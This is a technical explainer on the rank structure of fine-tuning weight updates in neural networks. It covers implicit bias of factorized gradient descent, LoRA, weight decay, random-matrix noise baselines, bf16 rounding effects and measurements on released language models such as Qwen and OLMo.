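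Gunasekar and colleagues changed only how the matrix was written, setting $M=UU^\top$ and training *U* from a starting point near zero instead of training the entries of *M* directly. Because *U* was square, this put no limit on the rank. In one test, they reconstructed a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. Training *U* recovered the matrix well, while direct training did not. On a set of about 100,000 movie ratings, both methods fitted the training ratings, but direct training had a test error of 1.00 and a trace norm of 20,912, compared with 0.26 and 8,876 for a factorized matrix. The smallest trace norm that fits those ratings is 8,391.

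From such results they conjectured that factorized gradient descent, with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, always reaches the solution with the smallest trace norm, which often has low rank. They proved this only for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. They also ran a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems on 3 × 3 matrices. Most solutions came close to the smallest trace norm when the starting norm of *U* was 0.00001 or 0.001, but the pattern weakened when it was 1.

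### Why a product strengthens what is already strong

The reason factorization matters is that each factor's gradient contains the other factors. A direction that is already strong in the product receives larger gradients and grows faster. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how much faster for a product of *N* matrices, $W=W_N\cdots W_1$. With infinitely small steps, the singular value $\sigma_r$ of the product changes at the rate

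$$\dot\sigma_r=-N\,(\sigma_r^2)^{1-1/N}\,\langle\nabla\ell(W),\,u_rv_r^\top\rangle .$$

The inner product at the end measures how quickly the loss ℓ rises as the direction $u_rv_r^\top$ gets stronger, so a negative value makes the direction grow. The factor in front depends only on the direction's current strength and the number of matrices. Suppose two directions have strengths 1 and 0.01, and strengthening either would lower the loss equally fast. In a single matrix (*N* = 1), the factor is 1 for both, so they grow at the same speed. In a product of two matrices, the stronger direction grows 100 times as fast, and in a product of three, about 460 times as fast.

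The equation requires balanced starting weights, meaning that $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$ for each pair of neighbouring matrices. Small random weights satisfy this approximately because both sides are close to zero.

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth by completing random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When few entries were known, products of three or four matrices recovered the rest much better than products of two. Factorized training also gave a lower effective rank, but a larger trace norm, than the solution with the smallest trace norm. When many entries were known, the two solutions coincided. They concluded that the trace norm had seemed to describe what factorized training favors mainly in problems where minimizing it also gives low rank.

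### Learning one direction at a time

A simplified case shows how unequal growth leads to low rank. Suppose training can see the whole target matrix, a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\mu_i$ that are all positive, and the product $UU^\top$ starts with strength α in every direction. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the strength of direction *i* at time *t*:

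$$\sigma_i(t)=\frac{\mu_i}{1+\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\alpha}-1\right)e^{-2\mu_i t}} .$$

Each strength stays near zero until roughly time $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$ and then rises quickly to $\mu_i$. For example, if the target has two directions, with strengths 0.4 and 0.1, and α is one millionth, the strong direction is half learned at about time 16 and the weak one at about time 58. At time 30 the learned strengths are 0.4 and 0.0004, so the matrix is almost exactly rank one, even though training will eventually reach the rank-two target.

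If only part of the target is known, training may fit the data before it reaches the later directions, and then the final matrix has low rank too. Li and colleagues show that factorized gradient descent from a vanishingly small initialization behaves like a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure starts from the zero matrix and adds a tiny rank-one term in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It trains until the loss stops falling, and if the matrix still does not fit the data, adds another direction and trains again. They prove this for the first direction under mild conditions. For later directions, they also assume that training passes close to each intermediate solution in a suitable way.

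They used this to refute the trace-norm conjecture by constructing a 4 × 4 completion problem. The solution with the smallest trace norm, 400, has rank two, but factorized gradient descent reaches a rank-one solution with a trace norm of 20,002.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out every other norm as well. Their example is the completion problem

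$$W=\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every exact solution has determinant −1 and therefore rank two. As the missing entry *x* grows, the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero and the entropy effective rank falls towards 1. Minimizing any norm would keep *x* bounded, which conflicts with driving the effective rank towards 1.

In factorized training with infinitely small steps, the determinant never changes sign. A random start makes it positive with probability one half. Suppose it starts positive, and training has already fitted the two ones and is bringing the last entry, *ε*, down to zero. The determinant is then $x\varepsilon-1$, which is positive only if *x* is larger than 1/*ε*. So *x* exceeds 100 once *ε* has fallen to 0.01, and it grows without limit as *ε* approaches zero. Every norm does too, while the effective rank approaches its minimum.

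The example is extreme, and the effect weakens gradually if the known zero is replaced by a larger number. Still, it shows that the bias depends on the model as well as on gradient descent, because gradient descent applied directly to the four entries would leave *x* at its initial value. Razin and Cohen therefore attribute implicit bias to the combination of an optimizer and a model.

### Subspaces that training leaves alone

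The results so far describe the product of the matrices, whereas a weight update belongs to a single layer. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, prove a theorem about the layers themselves. They train a product of *d* × *d* matrices to match a target of rank *r*. Each matrix $W_l$ starts as an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a number $\epsilon_l$, so all its singular values are equal. At every later step,

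$$W_l(t)=U_l\begin{pmatrix}\widetilde W_l(t)&0\\0&\rho_l(t)\,I\end{pmatrix}V_l^\top ,$$

where $U_l$ and $V_l$ never change. All the real learning takes place in the block $\widetilde W_l$, which has only 2*r* rows and columns. The other *d* − 2*r* singular values remain equal to one another, at $\rho_l$. With *d* = 30 and *r* = 3, for example, six directions learn and 24 do not.

The number 2*r* arises because the target-dependent part of the gradient has rank *r*. A direction plays no role in learning if that part of the gradient has no component along the direction's input vector or its output vector. Each of these two conditions excludes at most *r* dimensions, so at least *d* − 2*r* directions play no role in learning.

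The theorem holds for a start of any size, but a low-rank update does not. Without weight decay, the common singular value follows

$$\rho_l(t)=\rho_l(t-1)\Big(1-\eta\prod_{k\neq l}\rho_k(t-1)^2\Big),$$

where η is the learning rate. If three matrices start at strength 0.001, their common singular values can fall by at most 0.001, and each layer's update has almost all its energy in the 2*r* learning directions. If they start at strength 1, a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 reduce the common value to about 0.67. The update then contains a change of 0.33 in every one of the *d* − 2*r* remaining directions, which makes its rank high. Training has to remove whatever the large starting matrices contributed outside the target.

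The result depends just as much on the assumption that the target has rank *r* and is fully observed in training. The small number of learning directions therefore reflects what the network has to learn. The theorem describes how gradient descent reaches a compact solution, but not which solution it reaches when solutions of different ranks are available.

Yaras and colleagues also found a few dominant directions when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The space spanned by the eight strongest input directions settled early, while the loss was still falling. Because they wrote each weight update as a product of three matrices, the experiment extends the theory of matrix products to a real language model but does not show what full fine-tuning would have done.

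*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, by Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), extends the theorem to a nonlinear network. The network has two layers with a smooth activation function between them, and only the first layer is trained. That layer's weights start as a small multiple of a matrix with orthonormal columns, and the input data are whitened (rescaled so that all input directions are uncorrelated and have equal energy). If the network has *K* outputs, most of each step falls within a fixed block of about 2*K* directions. The bound on the rest depends on how far the gradient's *K* strongest directions have rotated since the start and on the strength of its next strongest direction.

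In experiments that met these conditions, the block accounted for almost all of the change in the first layer. In deeper networks, smooth activation functions kept the other directions much closer to their starting values than ReLU did.

The number of outputs, *K*, limits the rank in this theorem. The theorem requires *K* to be less than half the input dimension, which is reasonable for a classifier with ten categories. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width of the model's layers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect low-rank updates in language models.

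### Starting from pretrained weights

None of these theorems about products covers ordinary full fine-tuning. They require weights that start near zero, or at least with equal singular values, and pretrained matrices have neither property. ΔW does start at zero, but in full fine-tuning it is a single matrix rather than a product, and for a single matrix the growth factor found by Arora and colleagues is always 1.

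LoRA is closer to the setting of the theorems because it trains a product, *BA*, that starts at zero. The match is imperfect because *B* starts at zero and *A* at random values, which is not a balanced start. Growth that favours strong directions could still help explain why Shuttleworth and colleagues found a lower effective rank with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even at the highest rank cap.

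Full fine-tuning involves a different kind of product, because the layers of a network multiply one another. The formula from Li and colleagues shows what happens to the bias when such a product starts large. Suppose again that one direction has to grow by 0.4 and another by 0.1. The table shows how far the weak direction has progressed when the strong one has completed 90% of its change.

| What training changes | Starting strength of both directions | Progress of the weak direction |
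|---|---|---|
| Product $UU^\top$ | 0.000001 | 0.04% |
| Product $UU^\top$ | 0.1 | 64% |
| Product $UU^\top$ | 1 | 86% |
| Single matrix | any | 90% |

The directions develop one after the other when their strengths start near zero, but almost together when the strengths start at 1, nearly as they would in a single matrix. With a start of 1, they develop together because each direction's growth factor depends on its total strength, which changes little when fine-tuning adds 0.4 or 0.1. The strong direction's change is about four times the weak one's throughout because the target changes are 0.4 and 0.1.

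Li and colleagues note that large enough initial weights can lead to lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network is almost linear in them. With squared error, gradient descent then finds roughly the smallest change to all the weights that fits the data, much as in the single layer. The number of training tokens still limits the rank, but gradient descent no longer tends to learn one direction at a time.

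Gradient descent can still have a different bias, toward directions that are already strong in the pretrained weights, because stronger directions learn faster in a product of matrices. Under the same formula, if two directions have starting strengths of 1 and 0.1 and need the same small change, the stronger one initially learns ten times as fast. An update that stops early may therefore concentrate in directions that were already strong, even if the task required equal changes in many others.

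Full fine-tuning may tend towards low rank more strongly than anyone has proved. Real networks have nonlinear layers and other loss functions, and not every run keeps the weights close to where they started. But for now, the theorems make implicit bias a much better explanation for concentrated LoRA updates than for concentrated updates from full fine-tuning.

### Weight decay acts on W, not on ΔW

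Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, favours low rank in theory even when the initial weights are not small. In *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) study the points where training with weight decay comes to rest. At these points the decay exactly balances the gradient, so $\lambda W=-\nabla L(W)$, where λ is the strength of the decay. Each weight matrix is then a multiple of its own gradient. In a deep linear network with a single output, the gradient of every weight matrix is one column times one row, so every weight matrix has rank at most one. For networks with ReLU and similar activations, they prove a looser bound on an average over the layers, which forces the matrices to be more concentrated in a few directions as λ increases.

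These results apply to *W*, whereas the evidence from fine-tuning concerns ΔW. With learning rate η and gradients $G_s$, gradient descent with weight decay gives after *T* steps

$$\Delta W=-\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T\big)W_0-\eta\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{T-1-s}G_s .$$

The first term, the decay term, is a multiple of the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and has the same rank. For a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 2,000 steps, it is 0.2% as large as $W_0$. If the rest of the update is only 1% as large as $W_0$, the decay term is a fifth as large as the rest.

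The conflict is clearer after very long training. If weight decay eventually reduced *W* to rank one, $\Delta W=W-W_0$ would have rank at least $\operatorname{rank}(W_0)-1$. For a full-rank pretrained matrix, a perfect low-rank bias in *W* would therefore produce an update of almost full rank. Weight decay can also make updates look misleadingly low-rank. If $W_0$ has one very strong direction, the decay term adds that direction to every update, whatever the task. Altaf's runs avoided both problems by using no weight decay.

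### When the needed change is known in advance

Other theorems assume the opposite, that the task requires a low-rank change, and concern whether training finds it. The training data come from a network with weights $W_0+\Delta_*$, where $\Delta_*$ has rank $r_*$. Training starts from $W_0$ and has to recover $\Delta_*$.

Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, show that the very first gradient already contains the answer in a linear layer. Before training, the error on input $x_i$ is $\Delta_*x_i$. With squared error averaged over *N* examples, the negative gradient is therefore

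$$-\nabla L(W_0)=\Delta_*\,C,\qquad C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_ix_i^\top .$$

When there are more examples than input dimensions and the inputs vary in every direction, *C* is invertible, so the gradient has exactly the planted rank. Zhang and colleagues assume inputs with mean zero and equal variance in all directions, so *C* is close to the identity matrix for large *N*, and one step of full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1 almost recovers $\Delta_*$.

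The LoRA-One paper proves that LoRA follows the first full gradient. The LoRA matrix that starts at zero never leaves an $r_*$-dimensional space set by this gradient, and the other matrix gradually aligns with it. The LoRA-One method therefore starts LoRA from the gradient's strongest directions. The paper extends the guarantees for this initialization to a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs.

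Earlier, Dayi and Chen (2024) analysed a rank-one version, in which the teacher network that generates the data differs from the pretrained network by a rank-one change. Zhang and colleagues consider this setting unrealistic because it trains only one of LoRA's two vectors.

Real activations often violate the assumption of equally varied inputs because they share a strong mean direction, which gives *C* one very large singular value. The first gradient still has rank $r_*$, but its energy may lie mostly in one direction even if the planted directions are equally strong. In that case, the inputs cause the concentration, while the task still determines the exact rank. Real training data also contain noise, which would hide the exact rank, so only the concentration could be measured.

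With enough data and time, full fine-tuning of the linear layer recovers the planted change $\Delta_*$ whatever its rank, so a full-rank $\Delta_*$ produces a full-rank ΔW. A low-rank ΔW in this setting would therefore be good evidence of a low-rank task. However, the theorems assume a compact change, so they do not show that real tasks are low-rank.

A planted change and an implicit bias can produce the same spectrum, and even the same matrix, in which case no measurement of the final matrix can tell them apart. Suppose one run is trained on all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix of ones and updates the entries directly. It ends with the matrix of ones, which has rank one because the target does. A second run has a target with 5 in the bottom-right entry and ones elsewhere, which has rank two, but the 5 is missing from the training data. If this run trains a product $UU^\top$ from near zero,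 it also ends with the matrix of ones, this time because of implicit bias.

Changing the data can distinguish the two explanations. If the second run's data also includes the 5, its result gains another direction, while the first run already has all its data, so its result does not change. In real fine-tuning nobody knows the target, so the spectrum of a single update is consistent with both explanations.

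## How updates compare with random matrices

Random matrices also have some directions stronger than others, but the updates in every fine-tuned model discussed below are more concentrated than random matrices of the same shape. The gap ranges from 2% to over 90% depending on the measure, which is why some researchers call updates high-rank and others low-rank. A gap of any size is consistent with both localized learning and implicit bias.

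### The spectrum of pure noise

Fill an *m* × *n* matrix with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation *s*, with *m* at least as large as *n*. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of its singular values. Almost all of them lie between $\sigma_-=s(\sqrt m-\sqrt n)$ and $\sigma_+=s(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$, with density

$$p(\sigma)=\frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2-\sigma^2)(\sigma^2-\sigma_-^2)}}{\pi s^2 n\,\sigma}.$$

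The upper limit, $\sigma_+$, is the noise edge. Multiplying the matrix by a unit vector chosen in advance gives an output with *m* entries of typical size *s*, so its length is about $s\sqrt m$. A unit vector chosen to maximize the output's length adds only about $s\sqrt n$.

The stable rank of noise follows directly. Each of the *mn* entries contributes $s^2$ to the energy on average, and the strongest direction has energy $\sigma_+^2$, so

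$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{mn\,s^2}{s^2(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}=\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}.$$

The size of the entries cancels, so the stable rank of noise depends only on the matrix's shape. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query matrices are 896 × 896, and noise of that shape has a stable rank of 802,816 / 59.87² = 224, a quarter of the maximum. The key matrices are 128 × 896, so noise of that shape has a stable rank of 114,688 / 41.25² = 67.4, or 53% of the maximum of 128. The key-shaped matrix has a flatter spectrum because 128 random vectors in 896 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With *s* = 1, its singular values run from 18.6 to 41.2, while those of the square matrix run from almost zero to 59.9.

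Altaf checked the formula on the difference between the weights of two untrained, randomly initialized copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The stable rank was 25.2% of the maximum for the query matrices and 53.6% for the key matrices. It averaged 43.6% across all the matrices in the model.

For noise, the fourth powers of the singular values add up to about $mn(m+n)s^4$, so the participation ratio is about $mn/(m+n)$. In a square random matrix, only about 1.3% of the singular values fall below 1% of the largest, and in the model's other shapes none do. A threshold count with that cut-off therefore includes 99.6% of the singular values of noise across the model's matrices, so an update can hardly look more diffuse than noise on this measure.

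### When a planted direction becomes visible

Now add one real pattern to the noise, a rank-one matrix $\theta uv^\top$, where *u* and *v* have length one and θ is the strength. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) showed for covariance matrices that such a pattern leaves no trace at the top of the spectrum until its strength passes a sharp threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012) worked out the threshold for the singular values of rectangular matrices. If θ is larger than $s(mn)^{1/4}$, the strongest singular value of the sum is given by

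$$\sigma_1^2=\theta^2+s^2(m+n)+\frac{s^4mn}{\theta^2}.$$

If θ is smaller, $\sigma_1$ stays at the noise edge.

At the threshold, the planted direction has energy $s^2\sqrt{mn}$ and the noise has energy $s^2mn$. The direction therefore separates from the noise once its energy exceeds $1/\sqrt{mn}$ of the noise energy, which is 1/*n* for a square matrix of width *n*. This is 0.11% for a width of 896 and 0.024% for 4,096. The table shows three planted directions in 896 × 896 noise with *s* = 1, where the threshold strength is 29.9. The overlap is the squared cosine between the planted output vector and the strongest output vector of the noise plus the planted direction.

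| Planted strength | Energy relative to the noise | Strongest singular value | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% | 59.9 | about 0 |
| 45 | 0.25% | 64.9 | 56% |
| 90 | 1.0% | 100.0 | 89% |

The planted direction in the last row has only a hundredth of the noise's energy, but it lowers the stable rank from 224 to 81 while hardly changing the threshold count.

Directions below the noise edge can still be useful. In *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026) examined the running average of gradients that the Muon optimizer uses in a 70-million-parameter language model. About 94 to 97% of its singular directions lay below their estimate of the noise edge. Together, these directions still agreed with an independently sampled gradient in every matrix analysed.

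A direction above the edge is good evidence of a signal only if the rest of the matrix is independent noise. There is some reason to assume this for networks trained from random weights, because part of the initial randomness survives training. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) trained small image classifiers and found that the weaker singular values fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law. In the first hidden layer of one network, about 14% of the singular vectors differed from those expected of a random matrix, and all of these had large singular values. When they trained networks far beyond the point where they fitted the data, the boundary between noise and information blurred.

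The assumption is harder to justify for ΔW, because subtracting the old weights removes any randomness left from initialization, so any noise must come from fine-tuning. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) attribute this noise to the random choice of training batches. They model the update as a low-rank task signal plus independent noise, and delete every direction whose singular value is below a cut-off that Gavish and Donoho derived for this model. For a square matrix, the cut-off is 2.86 times the median singular value.

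That rule draws a boundary between signal and noise even when the spectrum has no gap. For example, if 896 singular values decline smoothly as $1/\sqrt i$, the rule keeps the first 54 as signal and discards the other 842 as noise. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) splits trained weight matrices in a similar way, but more cautiously treats the split as a modelling device.

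### The same update is 2% or 78% below noise

Altaf's instruction-tuning run on Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how much the choice of measure matters. The random-matrix and update values are shares of the maximum rank, averaged over the model's matrices. The gap is the percentage by which the update's value falls below the random matrix's, and the last column gives this gap for the same kind of run on SmolLM2-360M.

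| Measure | Random matrix | Update | Gap | Gap, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 99.6% | 97.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Entropy effective rank | 92.8% | 81.6% | 12% | 17% |
| Energy rank | 71.6% | 54.1% | 24% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 75.4% | 38.1% | 49% | 78% |
| Stable rank | 43.6% | 9.7% | 78% | 93% |

All five measures use the same singular values, and those that give more weight to the strongest directions show a larger gap between updates and noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of an update's energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. Raising the cut-off of the threshold count from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens its gap from 2% to 18%. Any spectrum with more energy in its strongest directions than noise has would show this pattern, so it is not specific to fine-tuning.

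Without its strongest direction, the update has a stable rank of 12.6% of the maximum, far below the 44.0% for noise treated the same way, so a single outlier does not explain the concentration. It also varies across the network. The update's stable rank is about an eighth that of noise in the query matrices but nearly half in the value matrices, which carry the content that attention moves between positions.

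Altaf also compared the updates with the pretrained weights, which are themselves far from random and have an average stable rank of 17.8% in Qwen. The updates are more concentrated than the weights they modify, except in the last matrix of each MLP, where the two are about equally concentrated.

### How updates can be both high-rank and low-rank

Most reports of high-rank updates use measures that give similar values for noise and real updates. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) computed the exact rank of the updates that turned the base models Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B into instruction-following models. Every MLP, key and value update had full rank. Gemma's query updates had ranks within 9 of the maximum, 2,048. They concluded from this that LoRA works because it limits a model's capacity to overfit, not because updates have low rank.

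The measurements show that the updates are not exactly low-rank, but slight noise alone can give a matrix full rank. The one clear exception in Gemma was the table of token embeddings, whose update had rank 97 out of a possible 2,048. This may be because few embeddings changed, since an update to only 97 rows would have a rank of at most 97.

The nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported have the same limitation because they are numerical ranks, which count the singular values above a small tolerance.

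Biderman and colleagues used a more informative measure, the energy rank, which is the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the energy. They reported values 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, or 160 to 1,600 directions if that rank is 16. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix the size of their model's attention matrices (4,096 × 4,096) needs about 2,100. An update could therefore need far more directions than LoRA allows and still be more concentrated than a random matrix.

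Altaf's updates are both high-rank and concentrated, because the strongest directions hold more energy than they would in noise, while the long tail still holds most of the total. The comparison with noise does not support the stronger claim that a handful of directions make up the whole update. The strongest direction in the Qwen update holds seven times the share of energy it would have in noise, but almost 96% of the energy is in other directions.

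### Thirteen released updates

Altaf's own runs were small, so the pattern might occur only in short training on little data. To check, Altaf measured thirteen updates between published models of up to 8 billion parameters. Seven turned a base model into an instruction-following one. Three came from successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open model: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. The other three specialized general models in code or mathematics.

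The threshold count was between 91% and 99% of the maximum for all thirteen updates. The stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise of the same shape. On average, between 22 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) and 243 (Qwen3-8B) singular values per matrix exceeded the largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix of the same size. The table shows both rank measures as shares of the maximum for seven of the updates.

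| Update | Size relative to the weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction | 7.8% | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction | 1.2% | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction | 8.4% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised | 9.8% | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% |
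| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% |

These figures don't link concentration to any type of training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction update is much more concentrated than the mathematics update. But at 0.5 billion, the code specialist's update, at 19.4%, is more concentrated than the instruction update. The three smallest updates are among the four most concentrated. Short training might leave updates both small and concentrated, but the models differ in too many ways to test that explanation.

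### Rounding can fill in the tail

Two of the OLMo updates show that a rank count can be misleading. Models are usually stored in bf16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that distance is usually lost to rounding. The Adam optimizer's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, which was 0.00002 in Altaf's runs. The first attempt stored the weights in bf16 during training, so 77 to 98% of them never changed, and the apparent update was an artefact of rounding. The final runs stored the weights at higher precision, and practically all of them changed.

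Rounding a finished model adds a small error to each weight, and these errors together form a weak, nearly full-rank matrix. This matrix fills in the tail of the spectrum and raises the threshold count, but it hardly affects the strongest directions. Altaf therefore simulated the rounding errors for each released update and used their largest singular value as a floor, since rounding alone cannot produce a stronger direction.

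In most of the updates, 91 to 100% of the directions were above the rounding floor. The share was 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13% for OLMo's DPO stage, and 3% for its reinforcement learning stage. Over half the entries of the reinforcement learning update were exactly zero. Its threshold count of 92% may therefore be mostly rounding, with a few real directions. Altaf's simulation probably overstates the floor, because a weight that barely moves gets nearly the same rounding error before and after the update, but the many zero entries also suggest that the count is mostly rounding.

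Mukherjee and colleagues found that most weights did not change and that the updates had almost full rank. Rounding a small update can produce both results by erasing most changes and leaving the rest scattered over the matrix, which casts some doubt on these findings. They may still hold for the unrounded updates, but the numerical rank of an update computed from stored weights is not enough to show that.

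### Two models with no common origin

Altaf's most instructive comparison began with a mismatch between OLMo's published files. The supervised model was trained from a separately published checkpoint from an earlier phase of training, rather than from the main version of the released base model, which would be the obvious candidate. The supervised model's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the checkpoint's and 0.00 with the main version's, so the supervised model and the main version did not start from the same random initialization.

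Subtracting the wrong base model still gave a difference that looked like a fine-tuning update. Its stable rank was 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the real update's 8.0%, while noise had 33.6%. No training run leads from one of these models to the other, so fine-tuning did not produce this difference.

The difference between two unrelated weight matrices is concentrated in a few directions because both matrices are. Suppose the two matrices have equal energy, and each has 4% of its energy in its strongest direction. If those directions are perpendicular to each other and to the rest of the other matrix, each holds 2% of the difference's energy. A 2,048 × 2,048 noise matrix would have only 0.2% in its strongest direction. A spectrum far from that of noise therefore doesn't even show that the right pair of models was subtracted.

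### Random updates of the same size

Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, fine-tuned seven pretrained models to recognise crops from sequences of satellite images. To hold the size of each update fixed, they compared it with random Gaussian matrices of exactly the same energy. The entropy effective rank of the real updates averaged 61% of the maximum in attention layers and 69% in MLPs, compared with 88% and 97% for the random matrices. The real updates had lower effective rank in both kinds of layer in all seven models. They were about 30% lower on average, roughly twice the gap that Altaf found in language models with the same measure.

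They also compared the 32 strongest directions of each pretrained matrix before and after the update, scoring their overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (the same space). Real updates left an average overlap of 0.39 in attention layers and 0.37 in MLPs, while random updates of the same size left 0.67 and 0.72. Fine-tuning therefore disturbed the strongest pretrained directions more than the size of the updates alone would explain. The one exception was a model with matrices only 128 wide, where 32 directions make up a quarter of the space.

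Other models in the same work had much more concentrated updates. When Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, a general image model, to outline objects in photographs, the entropy effective rank of the updates was only 5% of the maximum in attention layers and 7% in MLPs. Random matrices with the same proportions would give about 88% and 97%. So full fine-tuning can produce updates with a much lower effective rank than random matrices, even by a measure that gives much weight to small singular values.

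That result depended partly on training time. In a longer run with twice the usual initial learning rate, the entropy effective rank, averaged over the network, rose from 11% after 10 passes through the data to 31% after 100, while the score on held-out images fell from 78% to 74%. The task stayed the same and the score fell, so the extra directions did not reflect a better solution. Some of the early concentration must have come from stopping training so soon.

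### Why the singular values of W say little about ΔW

Some researchers have compared the spectrum of the whole weight matrix before and after training, which is far less sensitive than examining ΔW. An update can change what a layer does completely without changing a single singular value of its matrix. Swapping the two rows of a matrix is enough:

$$W_{\text{before}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{after}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

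The weight matrices before and after the update both have singular values 3 and 1, so every rank measure gives them the same value. But the layer now sends each signal to the wrong output, and the update has twice the energy of the original matrix. The update has rank one, which you can't tell from the singular values of *W*.

For small updates, the singular value $\sigma_i$ of *W* changes by approximately $u_i^\top\Delta W v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input singular vectors. If *W* is square with width *n*, these changes depend on only *n* of the $n^2$ numbers needed to describe ΔW, and those *n* numbers contain about 1/*n* of a random update's energy. In a matrix 1,000 wide, a random update a tenth as large as *W* changes a typical singular value by only about 0.3%.

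In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) tested whether this small visible part matters. They studied twelve sequences of released models and split each update into a part that rescales the pretrained singular directions and a remainder that mixes them or adds new ones. The cosine similarity between the old and new lists of singular values was above 0.9999 every time, but this measure is not very sensitive, since changing each value up or down by 1% would still give 0.99995. They then removed the rescaling part from the 25 updates that had clearly improved the model's average score on five mathematics tests. In 24 cases the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's, so most of the improvement came from changes that barely affect the singular values of *W*. The exception, a small model trained on the output of a much larger one, lost 20.3 points.

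In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion from an unchanged spectrum. They measured the entropy effective rank of *W* in pairs of base and instruction-following models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, and found nearly identical values within each pair in every layer they examined. In one key matrix of Qwen3-14B, both values were 935. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, and inferred that it largely preserves the spaces spanned by the pretrained singular directions.

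The effective rank cannot support that inference, because it depends only on the singular values, not on directions. Altaf reproduced the measurement and added random updates of the same size as the real ones. In all seven pairs of base and instruction-following models, neither kind of update changed the effective rank of *W* by more than 0.5%. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed it by 0.13% and a random one by 0.50%, but the random one destroyed most of the model's ability to solve school-level math problems.

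The real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones did, so they have some structure that affects *W*. But the effective rank stays almost the same whether training improves a model or noise ruins it, so it can't show whether the training was superficial or deep.

The same insensitivity once made updates look like noise. Altaf reports that Biderman and colleagues compared the spectrum of a fine-tuned matrix with that of the pretrained matrix plus weak Gaussian noise, found them alike and concluded that the update was unremarkable. Another group took an unchanged spectrum of *W* as a sign that training was superficial. Measuring ΔW directly would have tested both ideas better.

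### What beating noise shows

A gap between an update and a Gaussian matrix shows that the update's entries are not independent random numbers. This is expected under both main explanations for concentration. The entries could depend on one another because they encode a compact change that the network learned, or because gradient descent favours a few directions as it builds up the update.

A gradient's entries can depend on one another even when there is nothing to learn and the errors are pure noise, because a mean shared by the inputs still produces a strong direction in the gradient. If that mean carries a third of the inputs' energy, the gradient's stable rank is about three, compared with 224 for an 896 × 896 Gaussian matrix. The shared direction then has about half as much energy as the rest of the gradient, while 0.11% as much would be enough to distinguish it from Gaussian noise.

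Pretrained weights offer some evidence that inputs shape strong directions in real models. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of three language models with the activations that entered them. The input singular vectors of the weights overlapped strongly with the directions in which the activations varied most when their singular values lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, and much less when they lay inside it. They interpret the outliers as learned features. But a matrix's gradient depends on its inputs, so directions in which the inputs vary a lot would tend to become strong under many different training goals.

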